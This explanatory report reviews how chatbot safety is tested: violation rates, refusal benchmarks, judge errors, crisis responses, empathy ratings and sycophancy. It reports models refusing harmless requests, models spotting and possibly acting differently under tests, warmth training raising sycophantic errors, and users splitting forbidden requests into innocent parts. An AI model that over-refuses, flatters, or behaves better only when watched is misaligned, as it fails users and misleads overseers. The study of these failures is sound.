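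OpenAI tests how its models handle self-harm using conversations that reveal the user's intent only when read as a whole. It reports significant gains for Astra on these tests and on separate tests for users under 18, which cover self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists a newer mental health test called MentalHealthBench.

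Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures how often a model gives a harmless response to a dangerous request. The *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The two models had similar results on mental health and child safety. Anthropic also tests harmless requests and says that Opus 5.5 rarely refused them.

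Anthropic has described testing how models respond to self-harm using three groups of single messages. The first group comes from people in clear danger, such as someone in crisis asking for details of a method. The second is harmless, such as a question about research on suicide prevention. In the third, the user's intention is unclear, as when they say the request is for a story. Separating the groups prevents a model from looking safe merely by refusing everything, though testers may still disagree about the right reply in an unclear case.

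Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers could see whether the newer model had improved but not how often it failed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Google has since released Gemini 4, completing that range in November 2026.

These tests mostly concern users who simply ask. Testers also check whether models still refuse when people deliberately try to get around their refusals, and OpenAI reports that Astra resisted such attempts much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

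### Why the percentages don't compare

Ranking the companies by their scores would be misleading because each one writes its own prompts, and the difficulty of those prompts has a large effect on the result. For example, a model that breaks the rules on 1% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones would have a violation rate of 2.9% if one company tested it on 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones. The same model would have a rate of 10.5% if another company used 500 of each.

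The companies also enforce different rules, so a reply that one allows as general information may count as a violation at another. AILuminate counts encouragement of disordered eating under suicide and self-harm, while Anthropic now tests the two separately. A model that handled suicide well and eating disorders badly would therefore score lower on self-harm in AILuminate than in Anthropic's tests.

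Scores from the same company may not be comparable either. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% for that model, about 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances. If that category is harder than the others, the average can fall even if the model does as well on the older ones. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its new ones, because the policies, prompts and graders have changed. To allow comparison, it reports its older models' results alongside the new one's.

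A fair comparison across companies would need an outside body to test all the models at about the same time, with the same prompts and judges. AILuminate was designed to do this, but it can compare only the companies that take part.

### Leaked prompts, high scores and other languages

Once prompts are public, they can end up in the next model's training data. The model may then learn to refuse those exact requests while still helping with similar ones. The main remedy is to keep the prompts secret, but comparing a model's scores on AILuminate's two prompt sets can also help detect the problem. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool, so a model should do about equally well on each. If it does much better on the practice set, its developer has probably trained it on those prompts or tuned it to them.

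The official prompts are hard to keep secret, because testing a company's model usually means sending them to that company's servers. MLCommons therefore has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. Secrecy also means that outsiders can't check the official prompts for errors or silly questions, so they have to judge the official set's quality from the practice set.

Scores close to 100% also make models hard to compare. A model that breaks the rules in 0.1% of replies does so half as often as one that breaks them in 0.2%, which matters if millions of people use it. But a tester would need about 23,500 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly twice as many as AILuminate's official set contains. Harder prompts make differences easier to see. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sets of harder dangerous requests and harder harmless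 ones, and OpenAI's difficult conversations serve the same purpose. A company that switches sets needs to run some older models on the new one to tell whether a lower score reflects a worse model or a harder test.

English-only tests can miss failures in other languages, since a model might refuse a request in English but fulfil it in Hindi if its safety training contained little Hindi. Ghosh and colleagues planned versions of AILuminate in French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese, and let suppliers combine machine translation with human revision. Translation alone could miss the slang that a teenager in Delhi would use to hint at suicide, so people who speak the language every day need to write some of the prompts. The judges also need to be checked in each language.

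Rules may also need to vary by country. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) argues that what counts as safe depends on law, culture and how people use the system. For example, advice on buying cannabis may be lawful in one country but assist a crime in another. AILuminate applies the same policy everywhere, which makes results easier to compare between countries, but the policy may be a poor fit for some of them.

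### Mistaken judges, suspicious models and missing filters

When violations are rare, even an accurate judge can distort the measured violation rate. Suppose 12 replies in 1,000 break the rule, and an LLM judge catches three-quarters of them but wrongly flags 1% of the safe replies. It will flag nine real violations and about ten safe replies, so more than half of its flags will be wrong, and the measured rate will be 1.9% instead of the true 1.2%.

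Testers can correct for this if people label a sample of the replies. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.99 − 1), which brings the estimate back to 1.2%. The correction is only as accurate as the human labels, and it needs enough real violations to estimate sensitivity. A random sample of a few hundred replies might contain only two or three. Testers can therefore label more of the replies that the judge flagged or that were hard for it to classify, as long as they allow for the uneven sampling in their calculations.

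One worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than Anthropic's other recent models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

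The two findings mean that a low violation rate could come from a safer model or from one that is better at spotting tests, though neither shows that these models refuse more dangerous requests during tests than they do for real users. OpenAI can also miss signs that a model has spotted a test, because it looks for them in the reasoning the model writes before it replies, and a model could respond to the cues of a test without writing about it.

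One remedy is to make test prompts resemble real messages, including their typing errors and irrelevant details. OpenAI partly does this by using real conversations. Anthropic also uses other evidence, including monitoring during training and research into the model's internal workings. A direct check would be to compare how often a model refuses the same kind of dangerous request in tests and in real use. If it refuses 99% of the time in tests but 90% with real users, the test score is misleading, whether or not the difference arises because the model suspects it is being tested.

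Many of these tests leave out parts of the product that people use. OpenAI runs its main tests of disallowed content without the product's other safeguards, and Anthropic has run its self-harm tests without the standing instructions that its chatbot normally receives. Both companies want to see how the underlying model behaves. This is useful because a filter can fail, and other companies may build products on the same model without one.

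If a test leaves out a model's filters, its score can describe replies that users never see. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology so that anyone can use it. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's filters block a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. A test of the underlying model would miss both the block and the substitute answer.

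Sending the same prompts to the bare model and to the finished product shows how their responses differ. MLCommons lists bare models separately from complete systems. OpenAI tested Astra's handling of self-harm and violence with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. A test of the finished product can go out of date quickly, because a company can change its filters or instructions without releasing a new model.

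## When does refusing do harm?

A model that declined every request would have a violation rate of zero on dangerous prompts, but it would be useless and could get people hurt. For example, a mother whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets might ask a chatbot how many are dangerous. If the chatbot treats her question as a request for a lethal dose and declines, she loses time and may not learn that she should call a poison centre. Testers therefore also need prompts that sound dangerous but that the model should answer.

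### Safe questions that sound dangerous

Over-refusal often happens when a safe request shares words with a dangerous one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to decline requests about killing may decline this one too.

XSTest, released in 2023, was the first benchmark devoted to models refusing safe requests. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, *RefusalBench*, 2026). It pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that use similar words, so a model can't do well just by reacting to keywords (*CourtGuard*, 2026). OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts, and later sets such as FalseReject are harder still.

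In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models. The table shows the share of safe prompts that each model refused. A reply counted as a refusal only if two LLM judges from other companies both labelled it as one.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
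| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to separate these models. FalseReject contains the kind of prompt that tends to provoke refusals, so its figures don't mean that Haiku 4.5 declines almost half of what people ask it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) show in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* how much the choice of prompts matters. Llama-3-8B, a small model, refused 2.8% of harmless prompts based on Wikipedia, 4.2% on XSTest and 11.1% on OR-Bench. None of these sets is a sample of what people send to chatbots.

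The table also leaves out requests that a company's filter stopped before the model finished a reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5. Adding these to its written refusals brings the total to 23.6%, which moves Opus 5 from the lowest rate of the six to the third highest. The user gets no answer either way, but the developer needs to know whether to retrain the model or adjust the filter.

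Over-refusal can also affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a message in which someone says they love their people and are proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B declined to respond in case the reply seemed discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Developers presumably meant this caution to protect minorities from abuse, but it can stop people in those groups from talking about themselves.

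### Weighing the two errors

Suppose model A refuses 98% of dangerous requests and 20% of safe ones, while model B refuses 94% and 2%, respectively. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a million requests include 1,000 dangerous ones and 999,000 safe ones.

| Per million messages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered | 20 | 60 |
| Safe requests refused | 199,800 | 19,980 |

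Model A prevents 40 dangerous answers at the cost of 179,820 more needless refusals, or about 4,500 for each dangerous answer prevented. It is therefore the better choice only if a dangerous answer does, on average, more than 4,500 times as much harm as a needless refusal. In general, the break-even ratio is:

ratio = (extra share of safe requests refused × number of safe requests) / (extra share of dangerous requests refused × number of dangerous requests)

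The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous requests are. If one message in 100 were dangerous, the ratio would fall to about 450.

It also depends on where the refusal rates come from. Suppose the 20% and 2% come from a test set like OR-Bench, and only one safe message in 100 resembles the prompts in that set. If the models answer all the other safe messages, A needlessly refuses about 2,000 of every million safe messages and B about 200. The break-even ratio is then only 45. A developer who used the benchmark rates directly would overstate the harm from caution by a factor of 100. The rates for dangerous requests can also be misleading if real ones are easier to recognise than the test prompts.

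The acceptable number of needless refusals depends on the danger. 180,000 of them would be hard to justify if the 40 extra answers explained how to shoplift, but easy to justify if one of those answers gave a terrorist a working method for making nerve gas. A developer can therefore be strict about weapons and lenient about petty crime, instead of choosing A or B for everything. Needless refusals also differ in how much harm they do. The programmer with the Python question loses a few seconds, while the mother may lose time that her child needs.

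Some researchers summarise both errors in one number, Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dangerous requests minus the refusal rate on safe ones. Model A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.92. Weidener and colleagues used J to compare 19 models on requests for help with designing proteins. The prompts came in sets of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the protein or its source organism was. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. J helps identify models that refuse indiscriminately, but it doesn't account for how rare dangerous requests are or how much damage an answer could do.

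A developer may be able to reduce either harmful answers or refusals of safe prompts without increasing the other. According to Weidener and colleagues, the OR-Bench paper found that among 32 models tested, safer ones tended to refuse more safe prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between such refusals and harmful answers across 21 models with public weights. That is too few models to rule out a moderate correlation, and the study's two judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Still, Qwen-2.5-7B made far fewer of both errors on OR-Bench than Airavata-7B. It refused 0.8% of safe prompts and gave harmful replies to 0.16% of toxic ones, compared with 40.7% and 11.7% for Airavata-7B.

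The harm a refusal does to the user is harder to measure. A model may refuse a request on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this inconsistency to compare what users did next in two large collections of real chats. For seven of the 13 combinations of model and data that gave precise estimates, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would write again by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

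The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and most of the models are now old. Kireyev also compared only messages that an automated filter had rated as at least slightly risky. A user who leaves after a refusal may have found the answer elsewhere, or may have given up on a plan to hurt someone, so the drop is a better measure of lost usage than of harm.

### OpenAI's safe completions

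In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle such requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier training taught a model to judge the user's intention and then either comply fully or refuse. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with a question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 gave a full technical answer when the question read like a physics exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

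The new training judges the reply instead of the request. First, the model sees examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. It then practises on further requests, and two other models score each reply between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is the product:

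reward = h × s

A complete answer that seriously violates the policy gets a reward of 0, because its safety score, *s*, is 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 would get 0.6, so training favors the overview. OpenAI also changed its policy on crime so that the test is whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but it should still refuse a user who says he wants to blow up a building.

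Yuan and colleagues made two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was about as safe on the rest, except that it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about crime, where the researchers think the extra failures were less severe.

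Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies and 87% of the other replies as safe. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety and helpfulness, but those models differ in many other ways.

These are a company's results for its own method. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because of how the scale works. It gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so a model trained to add advice to its refusals was bound to score higher. The human comparison is better evidence because the reviewers could have judged the added advice useless.

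A stronger objection is that users can combine partial answers to get forbidden information. Suppose again that this information is a bakery's secret shortbread recipe. A user could ask about the ingredients in one conversation, the proportions in another and the baking time in a third. Each reply might pass as general advice, but together they would give him the recipe. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers push models from general discussion towards specifics, but their reward scores one reply at a time.

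Refusal training doesn't solve this problem, as o3's answer about fireworks shows. An attacker who splits a plan into innocent questions may get a complete answer to each. The objection is therefore more a reason to look for warning signs across a user's conversations, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, than to return to bare refusals. Researchers could measure the risk by giving one group partial answers and another only a search engine, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless task of similar difficulty.

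A count of refusals also misses partial answers. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still gave some help with the most dangerous proteins. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### When the user may be suicidal

Yuan and colleagues report results for crime, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not for self-harm. Suicidal users present a different problem, because the conversation may be part of the help. A chatbot can withhold suicide methods and continue the conversation, or it can reply with only a hotline number. The second reply passes a test that checks only for dangerous information, but the user may already have called that number or be too frightened to call.

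In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues studied how one model, OLMo-2-32b, responds as someone reveals more about their suicide risk. The Allen Institute for AI released the model in 2025 with its code and training data. The team, from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, recruited 40 mental health professionals and three trainees in the United States.

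The participants played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a psychiatric hospital stay, one per message. The order differed between clients, and participants put each disclosure into their own words. After each of the 829 replies, they recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific service to contact and invited the client to say more.

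The model almost always expressed empathy and advised seeking support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited the client to continue in 14%. Invitations became rarer as conversations went on. When the seventh message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the same disclosure came first. The model named the risk 85% of the time when a first message disclosed past self-injury, but only 27% of the time when it disclosed past suicidal thoughts.

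Judd and colleagues worry that a user could see it as withdrawal when a chatbot stops asking questions. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they fear being judged may feel dismissed and become less willing to tell anyone else. The study didn't test this, because the clients were fictional. OLMo-2-32b stopped inviting the client to go on, but it didn't end any conversation, and a user might not notice the change. It also became more likely to name the risk as the conversation continued.

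The study can't show why the invitations declined, because every new message also added a risk factor. The model might make fewer invitations in any long conversation. A comparison with harmless conversations of the same length would show whether the mention of suicide risk caused the decline.

The analysis allowed for some participants being stricter than others, but only one person rated each reply, so the study can't show how often two clinicians would have agreed. An earlier study that used the same five questions found substantial agreement, with an average kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Other models may behave differently from the one tested, which Judd and colleagues compare with GPT-4o mini, a model far behind today's leading ones.

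### Handing over or carrying on

The case for referring someone in crisis to human help early is that a chatbot can't do what the person may need. It can't see whether he has been drinking, take the tablets out of his house or sit with him until his sister arrives. It may also misjudge the danger, and a long, comforting conversation could delay a call to someone who can help. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered testers in apparent crisis a direct way to call or text 988, the national crisis line, and held firm when they pushed back. The group still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, arguing that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere.

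Those who favor keeping the conversation open cite research on suicide prevention. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking patients about suicide doesn't give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts, and a review of nearly 50 years of trials, which found that treatments addressing suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. Suicidal impulses can pass, so further conversation may help someone get through one. It may also encourage a lonely person to seek help again. But this research is about treatment by people, many of them trained clinicians, and a chatbot that asks the same questions badly might not have the same effect.

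The two positions are partly compatible, because a chatbot can give a crisis number and keep listening. Anthropic says that Claude is no substitute for professional care, but it has also told Claude not to end a chat when the user may be about to hurt themselves, according to *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*. The choice is harder when the user says they won't call. Some would have the chatbot repeat the advice and say little else, so that it doesn't become a substitute for human help. Others would have it ask what is stopping them and try to make the call easier.

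A chatbot's response should also depend on how urgent the danger is. Several of the disclosures in the study by Judd and colleagues, such as a diagnosis of depression, don't by themselves call for an emergency response, and few people would want a chatbot to end the discussion because of them. But if someone has just taken an overdose, getting an ambulance is more urgent than talking further about their feelings.

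The best evidence would come from a randomised trial. A company could have its chatbot give all participants the same crisis information and encourage them to contact a person, then either say little more or keep talking, depending on their group. Researchers would measure whether participants contacted a crisis line, friend or clinician, how distressed they felt the next day, and whether they hurt themselves in the following months. Participants would need to agree in advance, while well, and clinicians would need to be ready to step in.

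Such a trial could fairly easily measure whether people contacted human help. If 20% of people did so after an early handover and 23% after a longer conversation, a trial with about 2,900 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suicide attempts are rarer, so a trial measuring them would need to be much larger. If 0.5% of one group and 0.4% of the other made an attempt, it would need about 70,000 people per group for the same chance of detecting the difference. Only a large chatbot company could recruit that many, probably over several years.

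Kireyev's method could give a quicker, less certain answer. A model may reply to one message with only a hotline number and to a nearly identical message with an invitation to talk. Researchers could compare what users did after each kind of reply, provided they matched the whole conversation up to that point and not just the last message. Counting who kept chatting would not be enough, because a person who stops may have called the crisis line or may have given up on getting help. If an app has a button for calling the line, the company could count how many people pressed it after each kind of reply.

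The case for an early handover would be weak if keeping the conversation open led more people to human help without increasing self-harm. But if people talked to the chatbot for longer and called no one, the worry behind early handover would be justified. The result may differ between people who plan to harm themselves that night and people who have felt hopeless for years, so a trial should report the two groups separately.

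## How is empathy in a chatbot's answers assessed?

In the study by Judd and colleagues, the model expressed empathy in almost every reply to a client at risk of suicide, but only 41% of those replies named a specific service to contact. A test that scored only empathy would have given the model nearly full marks.

### Recognising a feeling, sharing it and caring

Suppose a woman tells a friend that her dog died this morning. The friend may recognise that she is grieving, feel some of the grief himself, and want to help, perhaps by visiting her. Psychologists call these three responses cognitive, affective and motivational empathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes them as understanding, "feeling with" and caring.

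Readers can judge from a written reply whether the writer recognised the user's feelings, because the reply describes them either correctly or incorrectly. They can't tell whether the writer shares those feelings, since a friend in tears, a bored call-centre worker or a language model could produce the same words. Concern is partly visible, because a reply can contain what a concerned person would say, such as a question about whether the user will be alone tonight, but readers can't see the motive behind it.

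Testers mostly measure perceived empathy, which is how understood or cared for a reader thinks a reply would make someone feel. This lets them assess replies without settling what goes on inside a model. Perceived empathy also matters because people who feel understood may say more and come back. But different readers can give the same reply different scores.

### Readers who don't know the author

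In an early and influential comparison, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer, and asked health professionals to rate the physicians' answers and ChatGPT's. According to Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the raters found ChatGPT's answers more empathic and of higher quality. ChatGPT's answers were also significantly longer. Busy doctors have little reason to write long answers to strangers on a forum, so the comparison may partly have measured how much time the doctors had.

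Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people chosen for their empathy. They wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies to each. In four experiments, 556 participants in total read pairs of replies, one human and one from GPT-4, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply reflected the person's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. The compassion score is the average of the three ratings, with the impersonal rating reversed.

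| Human writers | Were the authors labelled? | GPT-4's score | Humans' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best five of ten online recruits | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| The same five | For half the participants | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| Five crisis-line volunteers | For half the participants | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

The difference in the first experiment was 0.73 standard deviations, which is large. GPT-4's lead was bigger for bad experiences than for good ones.

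The crisis-line volunteers were at a disadvantage because they were trained for telephone calls, in which they can hear a voice and ask another question, but here they had to write a single message to an invented stranger. There were also only five of them, and the raters were onlookers who had not lived through the experiences. The results show that GPT-4 can write a sympathetic message that onlookers prefer, but not that it would do better on a crisis line.

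In the last experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. GPT-4 scored higher on all three. Agreeing with the person counted as a sign of validation. That is usually harmless when someone's dog has died, but a reply could also score well on validation by agreeing with someone who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him.

### The effect of an AI label

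Labels identifying who wrote each reply reduced GPT-4's lead over the crisis-line volunteers from 0.83 points to 0.38. The replies themselves also differed in that comparison. Rubin and colleagues isolated the label's effect by using only AI-generated replies and telling some people that a human had written them. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions after reading them.

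Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes the first of these studies. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. They then rated the reply's empathy. In the original study of 725 participants, labelling the reply as human raised ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao repeated the study as a class project with a different model and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations among the 272 people in the final analysis. The replication has not been peer reviewed, but it followed the original procedure closely.

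Whether a reply was labelled as human or AI mattered most for the parts of empathy that text can't demonstrate, such as shared feeling. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared emotion and care accounted for most of the effect. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly changed ratings of shared feeling and concern, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. People seem fairly willing to accept that an AI has understood them, but less willing to believe that it feels for them.

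This is compatible with the finding that people preferred GPT-4's replies even when they knew who had written them, because the wording may have helped GPT-4 more than the label hurt it. Blind ratings probably overstate how empathic a chatbot seems in use, since most people who use ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine.

### Automated tests of emotional intelligence

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated benchmarks. EQ-Bench, for example, has used short scenes in which the model must rate how strongly a character feels several emotions. Suppose a brother jokes at dinner about his sister's failed exam, and she laughs but leaves the table early. The model might rate her embarrassment at 7 out of 10 and her amusement at 3. If the answer key gives 8 and 1, a program can calculate the total error, which is three points.

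This tests only whether a model can recognize the feelings of a character in a story. A model that identifies the sister's embarrassment might still give bad advice if she wrote to it herself. The answer key also records what the test's writers thought she felt, and another careful reader might have thought she was angry.

Other automated tests have the model reply to a distressed person and use an LLM judge to rate the reply. This is closer to ordinary use, but the judge may give overly high scores to long or agreeable replies. As with refusal tests, people need to check the scores, ideally including some who have been in the distressed person's situation.

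### Simulated teenagers in crisis

Clinicians can judge whether a reply is safe as well as whether it sounds kind. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, including 10 general assistants and 15 companion chatbots, in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). One researcher posed as a teenager and presented each chatbot with three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, for a total of 75 conversations.

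Two paediatricians scored each conversation from 1 to 3 for empathy, clarity and clinical appropriateness, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. They also recorded whether the chatbot recognised the need for professional care and whether it referred the teenager to a specific resource. The table shows how many conversations received the top score or a "yes".

| | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) | All (75 conversations) |
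|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 29 | 32 | 61 |
| Empathic | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Recognised the need for care | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Clinically appropriate | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Referred to a specific resource | 22 | 5 | 27 |

Of the 47 conversations that got the top score for empathy, at least 20 did not refer the teenager to a specific source of help, since only 27 conversations overall included a referral. At least 12 of the 47 fell short on appropriateness. Companion chatbots accounted for at least 14 of the 20 and nine of the 12.

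The general assistants did better than the companions on every measure, so empathy and safety can go together. But a high empathy score doesn't reliably show that a particular reply is safe. Some replies were neither empathetic nor safe, and Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* quotes a chatbot that told the suicidal teenager to go ahead and die.

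Brewster told Science News that it was hard to make a general statement about quality because the team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians. One researcher played every teenager. The paediatricians resolved their disagreements by discussion, so their final scores don't show how often they agreed at first. The 45 companion conversations came from only 15 chatbots, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

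The study dates from 2025, and some of these failures may now be less common. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that chatbots have become significantly better at responding when a simulated young person says outright that they want to die, but teenagers often hint at it instead. The review also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm.

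### Training a model to be warmer

Developers who want a chatbot to be good company may train it to sound warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether such training makes a chatbot less accurate. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

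The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The warm versions were wrong more often, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm version |
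|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but two of these averages are below it and the other three are near its lower end. Even the smaller increases could matter in a medical conversation. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one may agree with it.

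To test whether any further training would make the models worse, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warmth therefore probably caused the warm models' extra errors, though the two styles may have differed in other ways. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

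The warm models refused the dangerous requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals did, so a refusal benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Most also did as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics.

One possible explanation is that people often soften the truth to protect someone's feelings. Warm language in human writing may therefore often come with reluctance to contradict, and a model that learns one may pick up the other. If so, developers could train models on replies that are warm but disagree with the user, such as those of skilled therapists. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They also don't know how often real users share something sad while asking a factual question, so they can't tell from the figures how many more errors people would encounter in ordinary use.

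### Agreement and its effect on users

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts or their interests support. In the warmth experiments, researchers could detect it because each question had a known answer. That method can't be used for questions without one, such as whether a man was right to miss his brother's wedding.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for the broader habit of affirming users' actions, views and self-image. A model can do this even when it contradicts the user. For example, if someone says they think they did something wrong, the model can assure them that they did what was right for them.

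To measure how common this is, the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Redditors can be mistaken, but it seems unlikely that they were wrong about half the time.

The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. The median model clearly took a side on 1,432 statements, so a typical model endorsed the action in roughly a tenth of all its replies.

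Three experiments tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the affirmed group's ratings differed from the other group's.

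| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. Participants still rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. Preferences like these help explain how RLHF can teach a model to flatter.

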